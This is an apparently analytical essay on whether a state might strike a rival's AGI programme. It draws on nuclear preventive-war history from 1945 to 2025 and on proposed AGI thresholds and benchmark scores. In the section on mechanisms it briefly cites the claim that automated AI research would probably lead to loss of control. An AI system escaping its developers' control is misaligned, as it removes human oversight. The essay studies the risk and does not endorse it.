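Nuclear deterrence protects only a state's most important interests. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat credible. If the United States lost the race to AGI, it could probably still deter an invasion of its territory, but not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. If China lost, it might no longer be able to resist American forces in disputes near its coast. These losses would be serious but much smaller than subjugation, so they would justify a much smaller risk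 of nuclear war.

It is less clear whether the threat of nuclear retaliation would deter a cyberattack that destroyed a country's power and water supplies. The victim might consider the attack serious enough to justify nuclear retaliation, but the attacker might gamble that it would not. Fearon thinks such cyberweapons would add another way to hold a population hostage, which nuclear powers can already do to each other.

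Conventional war would also remain difficult. The political scientist Alex Weisiger argues in his Perry World House essay on AGI and international security that better decisions would not guarantee victory, because opponents learn to be unpredictable. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a successful deception, and French and British generals could have encircled the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. AGI might identify the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail.

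Speed might bring larger gains, for example by letting swarms of drones overwhelm local defences. But opponents would adapt, as both sides have done in Ukraine by jamming drones and hanging nets to stop them. Modern firepower also destroys equipment quickly, so the advantage would depend on how fast factories could replace it. Even complete victory on the battlefield might not produce the desired political result. The United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq despite its military strength.

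Weisiger's argument is most convincing when the two sides have similar technology. He cites the Iraq War as a warning to any military that fights an elite opponent without being ready for modern battle. A state many years behind in AI might be in that position. Fearon concedes that if only one side could find every cyber intrusion in its own systems while disabling the other side's communications and sensors, its conventional forces could benefit greatly, at least for a while. He does not know whether this is realistic.

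### Stokes's five mechanisms

AGI could also change the balance of power without war. In the CNAS report, Stokes proposes five mechanisms through which the United States or China might gain or lose power, and considers the limits of each.

The first mechanism is economic growth and productive capacity. Hendrycks and colleagues think advanced AI chips may come to define a nation's power, because AI agents could do the work of a skilled labour force. Over many years this could greatly change the balance of power between the two countries. But Fearon's point about North Korea applies here too, because a richer state still cannot safely invade a nuclear power.

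AGI could also give a state more influence over the global information environment. Fearon expects it to make propaganda more effective, but mostly at spreading distrust and division. Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and suspicion of AI propaganda might strengthen nationalist resistance. Such propaganda is therefore better suited to weakening a rival than to controlling it.

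The case that AGI would give a rival decisive power depends mainly on new military capabilities. But large-scale misalignment or loss of control could ruin the country that built the AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues say that if people let automated research run at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default". In that case, the process that was supposed to give a state decisive power would probably leave it unable to control its own technology. Other countries could still have reason to stop it, but the reason would be fear of an accident, which would apply equally to their own programmes.

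The last mechanism is AGI's downstream political effects. Stokes's wish to cushion AGI's effects on society suggests AGI could weaken a country from within. A rival that assumed AGI could only strengthen its opponent would overestimate the threat.

### What a lead of months is worth

Suppose one country is six months behind another, and automating research makes progress ten times faster in each. By the time the follower automates its research, the leader has spent six months at the higher speed and made as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. The gap in capability is ten times as large as before. But the follower is now moving at the higher speed too, so it will reach the leader's current level in six months, and its lag in time is still six months.

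The leader would therefore have six months to use AI far better than its rival's. It might spend them sabotaging the rival's programme, which could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a first-mover advantage could last for years or indefinitely. But if the leader needed several years to build and deploy new weapons, the rival would catch up long before they were ready.

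Automated research also might not speed up progress this much, a question that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) leaves open. Additional computing power and data seem to bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to extend a lead than to catch up. More efficient algorithms might avoid this problem, because each generation of AI could discover better algorithms for the next, but these discoveries might also become harder to make. Evidence that AI systems are writing more of a laboratory's code would not settle the question, because further improvements may be getting harder to find.

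Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also lean towards the IAPS view that the size of the gap matters more than any single step, and add that a rival could narrow the gap by stealing model weights. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means that a company can resist the best-resourced states.

By current estimates, the American lead in AI is short. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* puts it at two to three months. If AI progress became ten times faster, even a lead this short could equal about two years of progress at the old pace. The article argues that economic advantage comes from spreading AI through the economy rather than from building the best model first, and that China is probably ahead in spreading it.

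A rival that attained AGI would still need time to turn it into military power. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumes that major economies and militaries would then need more than a few years to integrate it widely. He assumes this delay even though he defines AGI as a system that can already improve itself. Fearon attributes the delay to the factories, engineering and training needed before a new idea can be used in war. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* similarly says that AGI could cause strategic surprise only after a military had integrated AGI applications into its forces.

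Cyberattacks are the main exception, because they do not require building factories. A country could attempt one within a short lead, so delay weakens this part of the argument least. The target can prepare by isolating its most important systems, but it cannot isolate everything a modern economy needs.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, assume that the major powers will reach important milestones so close together that the first to arrive could not reshape the international order. They add that the leading power would be uncertain how large its advantage was and how long it would last, which would discourage drastic action. If they are right, a rival's reaching AGI is a poor reason to attack. A lead that was growing from months to years while the defender's nuclear forces were becoming easier to find would be a more serious warning.

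### When leaders believe in decisive power

Leaders can still go to war over an advantage that does not exist, so Mueller gives their beliefs more weight than the facts. If officials in Beijing believed that the United States was about to become safe from nuclear retaliation, they might consider an attack even if Fearon is right that such safety is impossible.

The leading state could also become dangerous if it overestimated its own power. Mueller includes hubris and perceived invincibility among the motives that might lead a government to use force. A leader who trusted a favourable simulation might attempt a disarming strike that was bound to fail. Fearon considers a planned attack of this kind unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

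Strong claims about AGI are common. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) predicts an "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought and the future of war. According to CNAS, the worry that the first to reach AGI could gain a permanent advantage motivates both the race and the calls for pre-emption. Mueller advises a leading country with an insecure rival not to exaggerate how much AGI will add to its power. He recognises that Washington has limited control over such claims, because AI companies have louder voices and want to attract investment.

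Beijing may not share these beliefs. The commentary on *PLA Daily Translation Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* describes China's AI plan of August 2025 as a policy for spreading AI through the economy, with adoption targets of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expect to make better use of it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, found little sign of a centrally directed Chinese effort to build AGI, but acknowledged that he could not see into the country's defence sector.

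A government can reduce both the danger and the false belief by making its second-strike forces harder to destroy. The rival would have less reason to think that a first strike could succeed, and the government would have less reason to fear one. The government could do this without knowing whether the rival had reached AGI.

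## What nuclear history shows about attacking a rival's programme

Since 1945, governments have several times considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb, and some have carried out attacks. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when one country targeted nuclear facilities or materials in another that had no nuclear weapons. These decisions resemble the decision over a rival's AGI because officials expected the rival to gain power, had some idea of when, and had to decide what evidence would justify acting first.

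### Preventive war against the Soviet Union

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. American officials knew the monopoly would end, so the United States was, in Fearon's terms, the declining state. The period is therefore an obvious test of Burdette and Demelash's view that a state with a monopoly is the more likely attacker.

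Some officers wanted to use the advantage while it lasted. General Orvil Anderson, who later ran the Air War College, was the main author of a report on the bombing of Japan. The report argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force meant for America's eventual destruction. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) explains that an American first strike would count as defence under this definition. This was a poor threshold because almost any large arms programme might meet it, and because Washington would have had to know what Moscow meant to do with its weapons years later.

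A similar proposal reached the White House. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended that the United States revise its idea of aggression and prepare to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The military's Joint Chiefs of Staff marked the relevant paragraphs for President Harry Truman and told him that the decision was political. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, wrote a covering letter describing legislation that would make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation", by which he meant a first strike, to prevent an attack.

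Truman did not adopt a policy of preventive war. He wrote in his memoirs that Americans did not believe in it and that war prevents only peace. Gentile treats this account with caution because Truman was describing the late 1940s in terms of deterrence, which shaped American policy only after 1950. Military planners in the late 1940s were mostly working out how to win an atomic war.

American military estimates gave a practical reason for restraint. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, examined the effects of atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. It found that the bombs would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will, and might strengthen it. According to the historian David Holloway, the next emergency war plan assumed that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. Soviet forces could meanwhile have overrun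 much of Western Europe, so America's allies would have suffered first.

Advocates of preventive war became more outspoken after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Shortly afterwards Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post.

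By then the government had formally examined the option. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a strategy review written in the spring of 1950 under Paul Nitze, listed four courses of action: continuing current policies, isolation, war, and a faster build-up of the non-communist world's strength. It rejected a surprise attack because atomic bombs alone would not make Moscow surrender and because many Americans would find one repugnant. It did not rule out pre-emption in the strict sense, since it called for American forces to be ready to strike, if possible, just before a Soviet blow landed.

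The review also contained a numerical threshold. *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security*, Air & Space Forces Magazine's reprint of the review under its formal title, calls the day when the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs a "critical date". It assumes that 40 to 60 per cent of the bombs sent would reach their targets, so a stockpile of 200 could put about 100 on the United States and seriously damage it. The threshold is based on the number of weapons needed to cause a particular harm, which makes it more useful than one based on whether the rival has "the bomb".

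The United States planned to respond by rearming. The National Security Council expected that stronger forces and better air and civil defences would protect America's ability to retaliate, and so delay the point at which a Soviet surprise attack would be worthwhile. A government can therefore set a threshold, take it seriously and still decide to respond with something other than an attack when a rival crosses it.

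The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in *A "Wasting Asset"*, an article named for the shrinking American lead, that preventive thinking remained common among senior officials well into Eisenhower's first term. Eisenhower had raised the question himself in his 1953 letter, but he also asked his officers what they would do, after winning, with a ruined territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok. By the end of 1954 his administration had rejected preventive war in its basic security policy. Both countries had by then tested thermonuclear devices, so a mistake would have been far more destructive than in 1945.

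### China's first bomb

The Kennedy administration came closer to planning an attack, this time on China. In January 1963 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable, and that the United States should be prepared to act unless Beijing agreed to stop. The threshold was therefore China's possession of any bomb, which made its first test the deadline. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified files to reconstruct what followed. One adviser remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy China's few nuclear facilities.

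Nitze, by now an assistant secretary of defense, asked the Joint Chiefs how to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. Their answer of April 1963 ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on the weapons facilities (in Burr and Richelson, 2001, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*). General Curtis LeMay, who had commanded the bombing of Japan, advised that using overt force was unrealistic, because even if bombing made China sign a treaty, nothing guaranteed that China would keep it. He also warned of retaliation and escalation if the United States acted alone, but thought that Soviet cooperation might make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender.

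In July 1963 Kennedy therefore told his envoy to Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up a planned NATO nuclear force that Moscow disliked, though his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected. Khrushchev was not interested. He said that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons, because those without them shout the loudest. He had his own reasons for saying so, since he could hardly discuss attacking a fellow communist state while quarrelling with it over ideology.

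American officials went on looking for options without the Soviet Union. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid, and Kennedy asked him whether 300 to 500 men could fly to the nuclear plant at Baotou without being shot down. In the autumn of 1963, the United States directed an unsuccessful attempt by Taiwan to fly an infrared camera over Baotou to learn whether the suspected reactor there was running. A running reactor would have been off limits, because bombing it could spread radioactive material. The Joint Chiefs drew up a plan for conventional bombing in December 1963, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same targets.

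Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, produced the most thorough analysis. He concluded in 1963 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia. Because American forces could reach China but Chinese forces could not reach America, he thought China would be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless its own territory was under serious attack. He expected China to seek political influence with its bomb, and thought the United States could counter this by reassuring its allies.

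In April 1964 he acknowledged that destroying China's nuclear facilities would remove India's immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But American intelligence might not know all the targets, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He thought an attack would "buy some time", perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt its plants underground with stronger air defences. As in the worked example, such a temporary gain would rarely be worth a war.

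Other officials disagreed with Johnson. Bundy thought his conclusions understated the political effects. George Rathjens, of the government's arms control agency, later complained that Johnson had undervalued how far an attack might discourage other countries. Rathjens also pointed out that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China. This was a fair criticism of any argument that relied only on the size of the two arsenals, though it would apply only once China had missiles, which it did not yet have.

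On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers met at the State Department and recommended letting China test a nuclear device rather than attacking without provocation. They would consider bombing China's nuclear facilities only if war broke out for some other reason. Johnson agreed the same day. His advisers still wanted to ask Moscow about joint action, but when McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador ten days later, the ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested its device on 16 October.

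Several things influenced the decision, and the documents do not establish how much each mattered. Johnson was weeks from an election in which he was running as the peace candidate, and he wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. Burr and Richelson also stress that Kennedy had called the Chinese bomb intolerable before anyone had studied closely what it would change or what an attack would achieve. Support for force weakened once those questions had been studied.

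An attack might also have failed. Analysts expected China to use plutonium from Baotou, but the bomb contained enriched uranium. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou had produced its first suitable material by January 1964, and a raid on Baotou alone would have left that material in Chinese hands. On the day of the test, Beijing declared that it would never use nuclear weapons first. China was later cautious, largely as Robert Johnson had forecast, although India tested its own device in 1974, as he had feared.

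### North Korea in 1994

Thirty years later, the United States considered a strike on North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon. In the spring of 1994, North Korea began to unload about 8,000 spent fuel rods without letting inspectors examine them properly. The rods contained enough plutonium for roughly five or six bombs. Washington's threshold was the next step, chemical separation of the plutonium, because North Korea could then move it to places where the United States could not find and bomb it.

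William Perry, the secretary of defense, had his staff plan a conventional strike on the Yongbyon nuclear site. He was confident that the strike would work, but he did not think the war could be confined to Yongbyon. North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and commanders told President Bill Clinton that the first three months of a war might kill or wound about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops. Perry preferred sanctions on North Korea and reinforcements for South Korea. While officials were discussing the reinforcements in June, former president Jimmy Carter called from Pyongyang to say that North Korea would freeze its programme.

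An agreement that October kept the plutonium plants closed for about eight years. It collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Still, the agreement delayed plutonium production for longer than Robert Johnson had expected an attack to delay China's programme, and without a war. The threat of conventional retaliation was enough to deter the United States, even though North Korea might have had material for one or two bombs at most.

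### The reactors in Iraq and Syria

Israel has twice destroyed a reactor before it started running. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin set the threshold at the loading of the fuel. He expected the reactor to start within months, and said that bombing it after that would release radioactive material over Baghdad. A threshold of this kind marks the point at which attacking becomes unacceptable, whatever the rival intends, so it pushes a government to act early and on weaker evidence.

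Israel's raid destroyed the Osirak reactor, but scholars disagree over whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 2005 that any delay was small, because Osirak was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French engineers and international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt to do so. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who drew on Iraqi sources and interviews, found in 2011 that the raid had mixed effects. Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without an organised effort. After the raid, Saddam Hussein began a secret uranium enrichment programme with far more staff and money. Enrichment was technically harder than making plutonium, but inspectors were not watching it.

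Iraq was still pursuing that route when a coalition led by the United States attacked it in 1991. Defenders of the raid say that Saddam might otherwise have had a working reactor when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Their argument is reasonable if Iraq could have evaded the inspectors, which Reiter disputes. In either case, ending the programme took a war and years of intrusive inspections.

Israel's strike on a Syrian reactor is the strongest example in favour of attacking. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs of the reactor, which Syria was building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. American intelligence agencies were highly confident that it was a reactor but had low confidence in the existence of a Syrian weapons programme, because they had found no plant for separating plutonium. President George W. Bush declined to bomb it on that evidence and proposed diplomacy.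 Israel again treated the reactor's start-up as its deadline, and destroyed the building on 6 September.

Syria did not retaliate, and it cleared the site rather than admit what had been there. Israel made this easier by not acknowledging the raid until 2018. There is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt the reactor, but the civil war that began in 2011 makes it impossible to know whether Syria would have tried. Supporters of the raid point out that Islamic State later captured the surrounding area.

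The same kind of attack, at the same kind of threshold, had quite different results in Syria and Iraq because the two countries' circumstances differed. Syria depended on foreign help for a single large building, and its government could pretend nothing had happened. Iraq had money, trained scientists and an alternative technology.

### Iran's enriched uranium

Iran's programme had no single reactor whose start could serve as a deadline, so its opponents watched its stock of enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons designers usually want about 90 per cent. Centrifuges raise the proportion in stages, but most of the work comes at the beginning, when they must remove a great deal of unwanted material. The standard formula for separating isotopes gives the following shares of the work for each stage, assuming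 the waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

| Uranium-235 | What the level corresponds to | Share of the work towards 90% already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | None |
| 3.67% | Iran's limit under the 2015 nuclear agreement | About 59% |
| 20% | Start of the "highly enriched" category | About 89% |
| 60% | Iran's most enriched stock in June 2025 | About 98% |

Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, given its enrichment level, uranium stock and number of centrifuges. The 2015 agreement was designed to keep Iran's breakout time at about a year. After Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment, and by early 2025 American estimates had fallen to about a week. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms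 of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the war began in June. That was enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, based on the agency's measure of about 42 kilograms per bomb.

Breakout time covers only the enrichment of enough uranium for a bomb. Iran would still have had to turn the uranium into metal, build a device and fit it to a missile, which could have taken months or longer. In March 2025 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel said that Iran had begun secret work on one and was stalling. The two governments could agree on how much enriched uranium Iran had but disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold, because they gave different weight to what its leaders had decided.

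Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, striking nuclear sites and killing scientists and military commanders. On 22 June American bombers hit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and submarine-launched missiles hit a complex at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

Estimates of the delay differed from the start. An early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which journalists obtained within days, put it at a few months. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and in July the Pentagon estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching again within months. These estimates partly measure different things, since a country can run a few surviving centrifuges long before it has rebuilt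 an industry.

Iran's 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium mattered more than the buildings that were bombed. Before the attack, outsiders knew the size of the stock to a tenth of a kilogram. Afterwards, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could no longer say where all of it was. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, and by November the IAEA had still not verified the stock. The bombing may have lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb, but it also deprived outsiders of much of the information they needed to estimate that time.

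Iran had begun to hide and bury its facilities well before these strikes. It had built Fordow inside a mountain and was digging a deeper site near Natanz. The effect that Robert Johnson predicted can therefore occur before any attack, if a government expects one.

The United States and Israel were at war with Iran again in 2026. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites a Pentagon claim to have struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. The attackers also killed Iran's supreme leader. The war was much more than an attempt to delay a nuclear programme, so it is hard to use as evidence about limited strikes. But the two countries attacked again within a year of a bombing that was supposed to have delayed the programme by up to two years.

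Iran's attackers could choose their targets but could not control how Iran would retaliate. Although it had no nuclear weapons, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the world's oil, with threats, mines and a small number of drone attacks. In early June Ferguson judged that Washington could not reopen the strait by force without unacceptable losses.

### When states attack nuclear programmes

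Individual cases can mislead, because people remember the dramatic ones. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state had attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They included attacks during ongoing wars, such as the Allied raids on the German-controlled heavy-water plant in Norway. They then tested statistically what distinguished these cases from the many in which nobody considered an attack.

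An attack, or serious thought of one, was more likely if the two countries had fought each other before, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverged. Governments respond to who is building the bomb as well as to how close it is to completion. For example, the United States did not plan to bomb Britain or France when they built nuclear weapons.

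Most surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation holds states back. States that feel sufficiently threatened accept severe consequences. This seems to contradict the decisions over China and North Korea, in which officials worried a great deal about retaliation. Both can be true, because the study counts serious consideration as well as attacks, and a government may consider a strike because it feels threatened and then reject it because of the likely consequences. Deterrence is also hard to detect in such data, since a government that fears retaliation badly enough may never consider an attack.

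The estimated effect of past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. An effect this large would be unlikely to appear by chance, but its true size is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 4.8. Other researchers later obtained the same figures from the original data and code, according to a public record of attempts to reproduce Fuhrmann and Kreps. This confirms the arithmetic, but does not show that the result would hold under different judgements about which discussions counted as serious. The number of cases is also small.

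Two of the three conditions apply to both the United States and China, which fought each other in Korea and have divergent interests. These would raise the risk of an attack in either direction. But only China is an autocracy, so the pattern suggests that the United States would be readier to consider attacking a Chinese AGI programme than China would be to consider attacking an American one. This is a weak prediction because the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, and both countries have them.

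### What carries over to AI

The nuclear cases are most useful as evidence of how long an attack delays a programme. The delay was usually shorter than the attack's supporters hoped, and what happened afterwards depended on whether the target still had the people, money and determination to try again. This should apply at least as strongly to AI, because researchers keep their knowledge if a data centre is destroyed. The attackers in the nuclear cases mostly hoped that something in the target country would change before the delay ended.

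Kennedy's approach to Moscow has no good parallel in a contest between the two leading AI powers. He wanted the other superpower to help, or at least to stand aside, while he dealt with a weaker third country. Neither AI power has a stronger partner to approach, and each is the country the other would be planning to attack.

Most nuclear thresholds are based on physical materials. A bomb needs a certain amount of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both are hard to make, and inspectors can weigh them. AI has a physical bottleneck too, in its advanced chips, and outsiders can measure computing power in FLOP. But nobody knows how much computing AGI requires, and the amount needed for a given result falls as algorithms improve. Analysts can estimate a country's nuclear breakout time from its uranium stock and centrifuge count, but they cannot work out from its chips how many months it is from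 AGI. Chips also have many civilian uses, while uranium enriched to 60 per cent has few.

Other countries can also detect a nuclear test. When China tested a weapon in October 1964, 11 of the 13 American stations able to detect the electromagnetic pulse did so, and aircraft collected debris from the explosion on more than 30 flights. A laboratory could finish an AGI without producing any comparable signal.

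Ferguson compares the American lead in AI to the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949. He thinks that Washington now shows much less restraint than Truman did, and that China may therefore act first. He thinks China would most likely try to control Taiwan's chip industry, perhaps by claiming a right to collect customs duties on the island's imports. This would target the supply of chips that AI depends on without bombing laboratories. The comparison supports his claim about Truman better than his claim about China, because the Soviet Union did not attack the United States when it was behind in the 1940s. It built its own bomb, stole what information it could, and relied on its army in Europe to deter an American attack.

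No government in these cases bombed the homeland of a state that could answer with nuclear weapons. The nearest exception is Iraq, which fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1991, during a war that had already begun, and did little damage. In 1969 the Soviet Union asked how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities, but China by then had a few bombs, and Moscow did not go ahead. In the nuclear cases, a rival became much harder to attack once it had a usable weapon, so officials in Washington and Jerusalem felt that they had to act before then or not at all. With AI there is no such safe period, because either country could retaliate with nuclear weapons however far it was from AGI.

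## Which criteria could define the threshold

A threshold for AI would need different criteria from the nuclear ones, because an AI programme has no fuel to load and no plutonium to separate. Stokes recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. Other writers would watch for automated AI research, particular dangerous abilities, or suspicious behaviour by the rival.

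Five tests help to compare these candidates:

- The criterion tracks the danger, so a programme that meets it is much more likely than others to give the rival a decisive advantage.
- Outsiders can observe it.
- A programme meets it early enough for others to act.
- Harmless programmes seldom meet it.
- The rival cannot easily hide it or fake it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI, set out similar conditions for a red line in *Refining MAIM* (2025). It said that a state should have to cross the line to do the forbidden thing, and that its rivals should be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. A government can keep its threshold secret instead of explaining it, but then the rival cannot know what to avoid.

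### AGI by definition

The most obvious threshold is "China has AGI", but it needs a definition precise enough for two analysts examining the same system to agree. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems by how well they perform and how general they are. Its performance levels compare systems with people, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, a "Competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone.

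*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes general systems of about 2024 as only "Emerging" on this scale. It also criticises the scheme for treating every system as either narrow or general, and proposes five degrees of generality instead. A government that wrote "AGI" into its plans would therefore have to choose a level of skill and a range of tasks. A "Competent" system might do the work of an average professional, but that is far short of the ability to find every Chinese or American submarine.

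*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) proposes a numerical score for AGI. Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, two of its 33 authors, also wrote the MAIM proposal. The paper counts a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The score is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The scoring method divides intelligence into ten domains worth ten points each.

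Each domain has parts with their own points. In long-term memory storage, for example, a system can earn four points for linking pieces of information, three for remembering stories and similar material, and three for exact recall. Graders award the points by hand, using the best tests they can find, and a total of 100 per cent counts as AGI.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
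|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total depends on how the scores are combined. A simple average lets a high score in mathematics make up for a zero in memory. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) averages over a range of such formulas to penalise imbalance, and gives GPT-5 about 24 per cent on nearly the same domain scores. If a government had set its threshold at 50 per cent, whether GPT-5 had crossed it would depend on the formula.

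*A Definition of AGI* warns that a system could score 90 per cent overall and still remember nothing from one day to the next, so it recommends reporting all ten component scores. It also accepts that different people may grade the same system differently. Such disagreement is tolerable in research, but two governments could not rely on the score to decide whether one of them may attack the other.

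*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, points out that a test designed for people may not measure the same ability in a machine. It adds that the psychometric definition leaves unclear whether a system that performs well only when prompted would qualify. Such a system might still help a state design weapons, but it would not run a research programme unaided.

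Google DeepMind has since proposed a different human standard in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which would compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. The paper proposes testing ten mental faculties with secret questions, having an independent party check the results, and showing where the system falls in the human range for each faculty. It describes existing tests as insufficient because they leave large gaps in areas such as attention, learning and social cognition, and because many good tests are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training.

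The larger problem is that an AI system's danger may not depend on whether it is AGI. *A Definition of AGI* lists several strategically important kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI able to engineer a pandemic, attack critical infrastructure, or do all of AI research by itself. A system with poor hearing and no long-term memory might still disable a power grid. A government that waited for a score of 100 per cent could therefore act too late, or attack a system whose abilities were mainly useful for office work.

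People also change what they mean by AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how little attention GPT-4.5 received when it passed the Turing test in 2025, although fooling a human judge in conversation had long been the popular standard for machine intelligence. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester criticises the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who helped write the ten-domain definition, for turning to a list of requirements that partly resembles superintelligence. Forrester's claim that AGI has arrived carries little technical weight, but a hawkish official could quote it.

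### How test conditions change the result

The results of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show why a government would do little to settle the argument over definitions by choosing one hard test and setting a score.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit group that designs AI tests. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

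The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. With these features, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Its best score in the Standard harness, at maximum effort, was 34 points lower, and the Standard results cost more.

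ARC Prize regards both results as valid answers to different questions. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and the adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. Burnell and colleagues compare the general problem to deciding whether a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. The better-equipped system is probably the relevant one for a military threshold, since a government would use every tool it had. But foreign analysts might not know which tools the rival had built.

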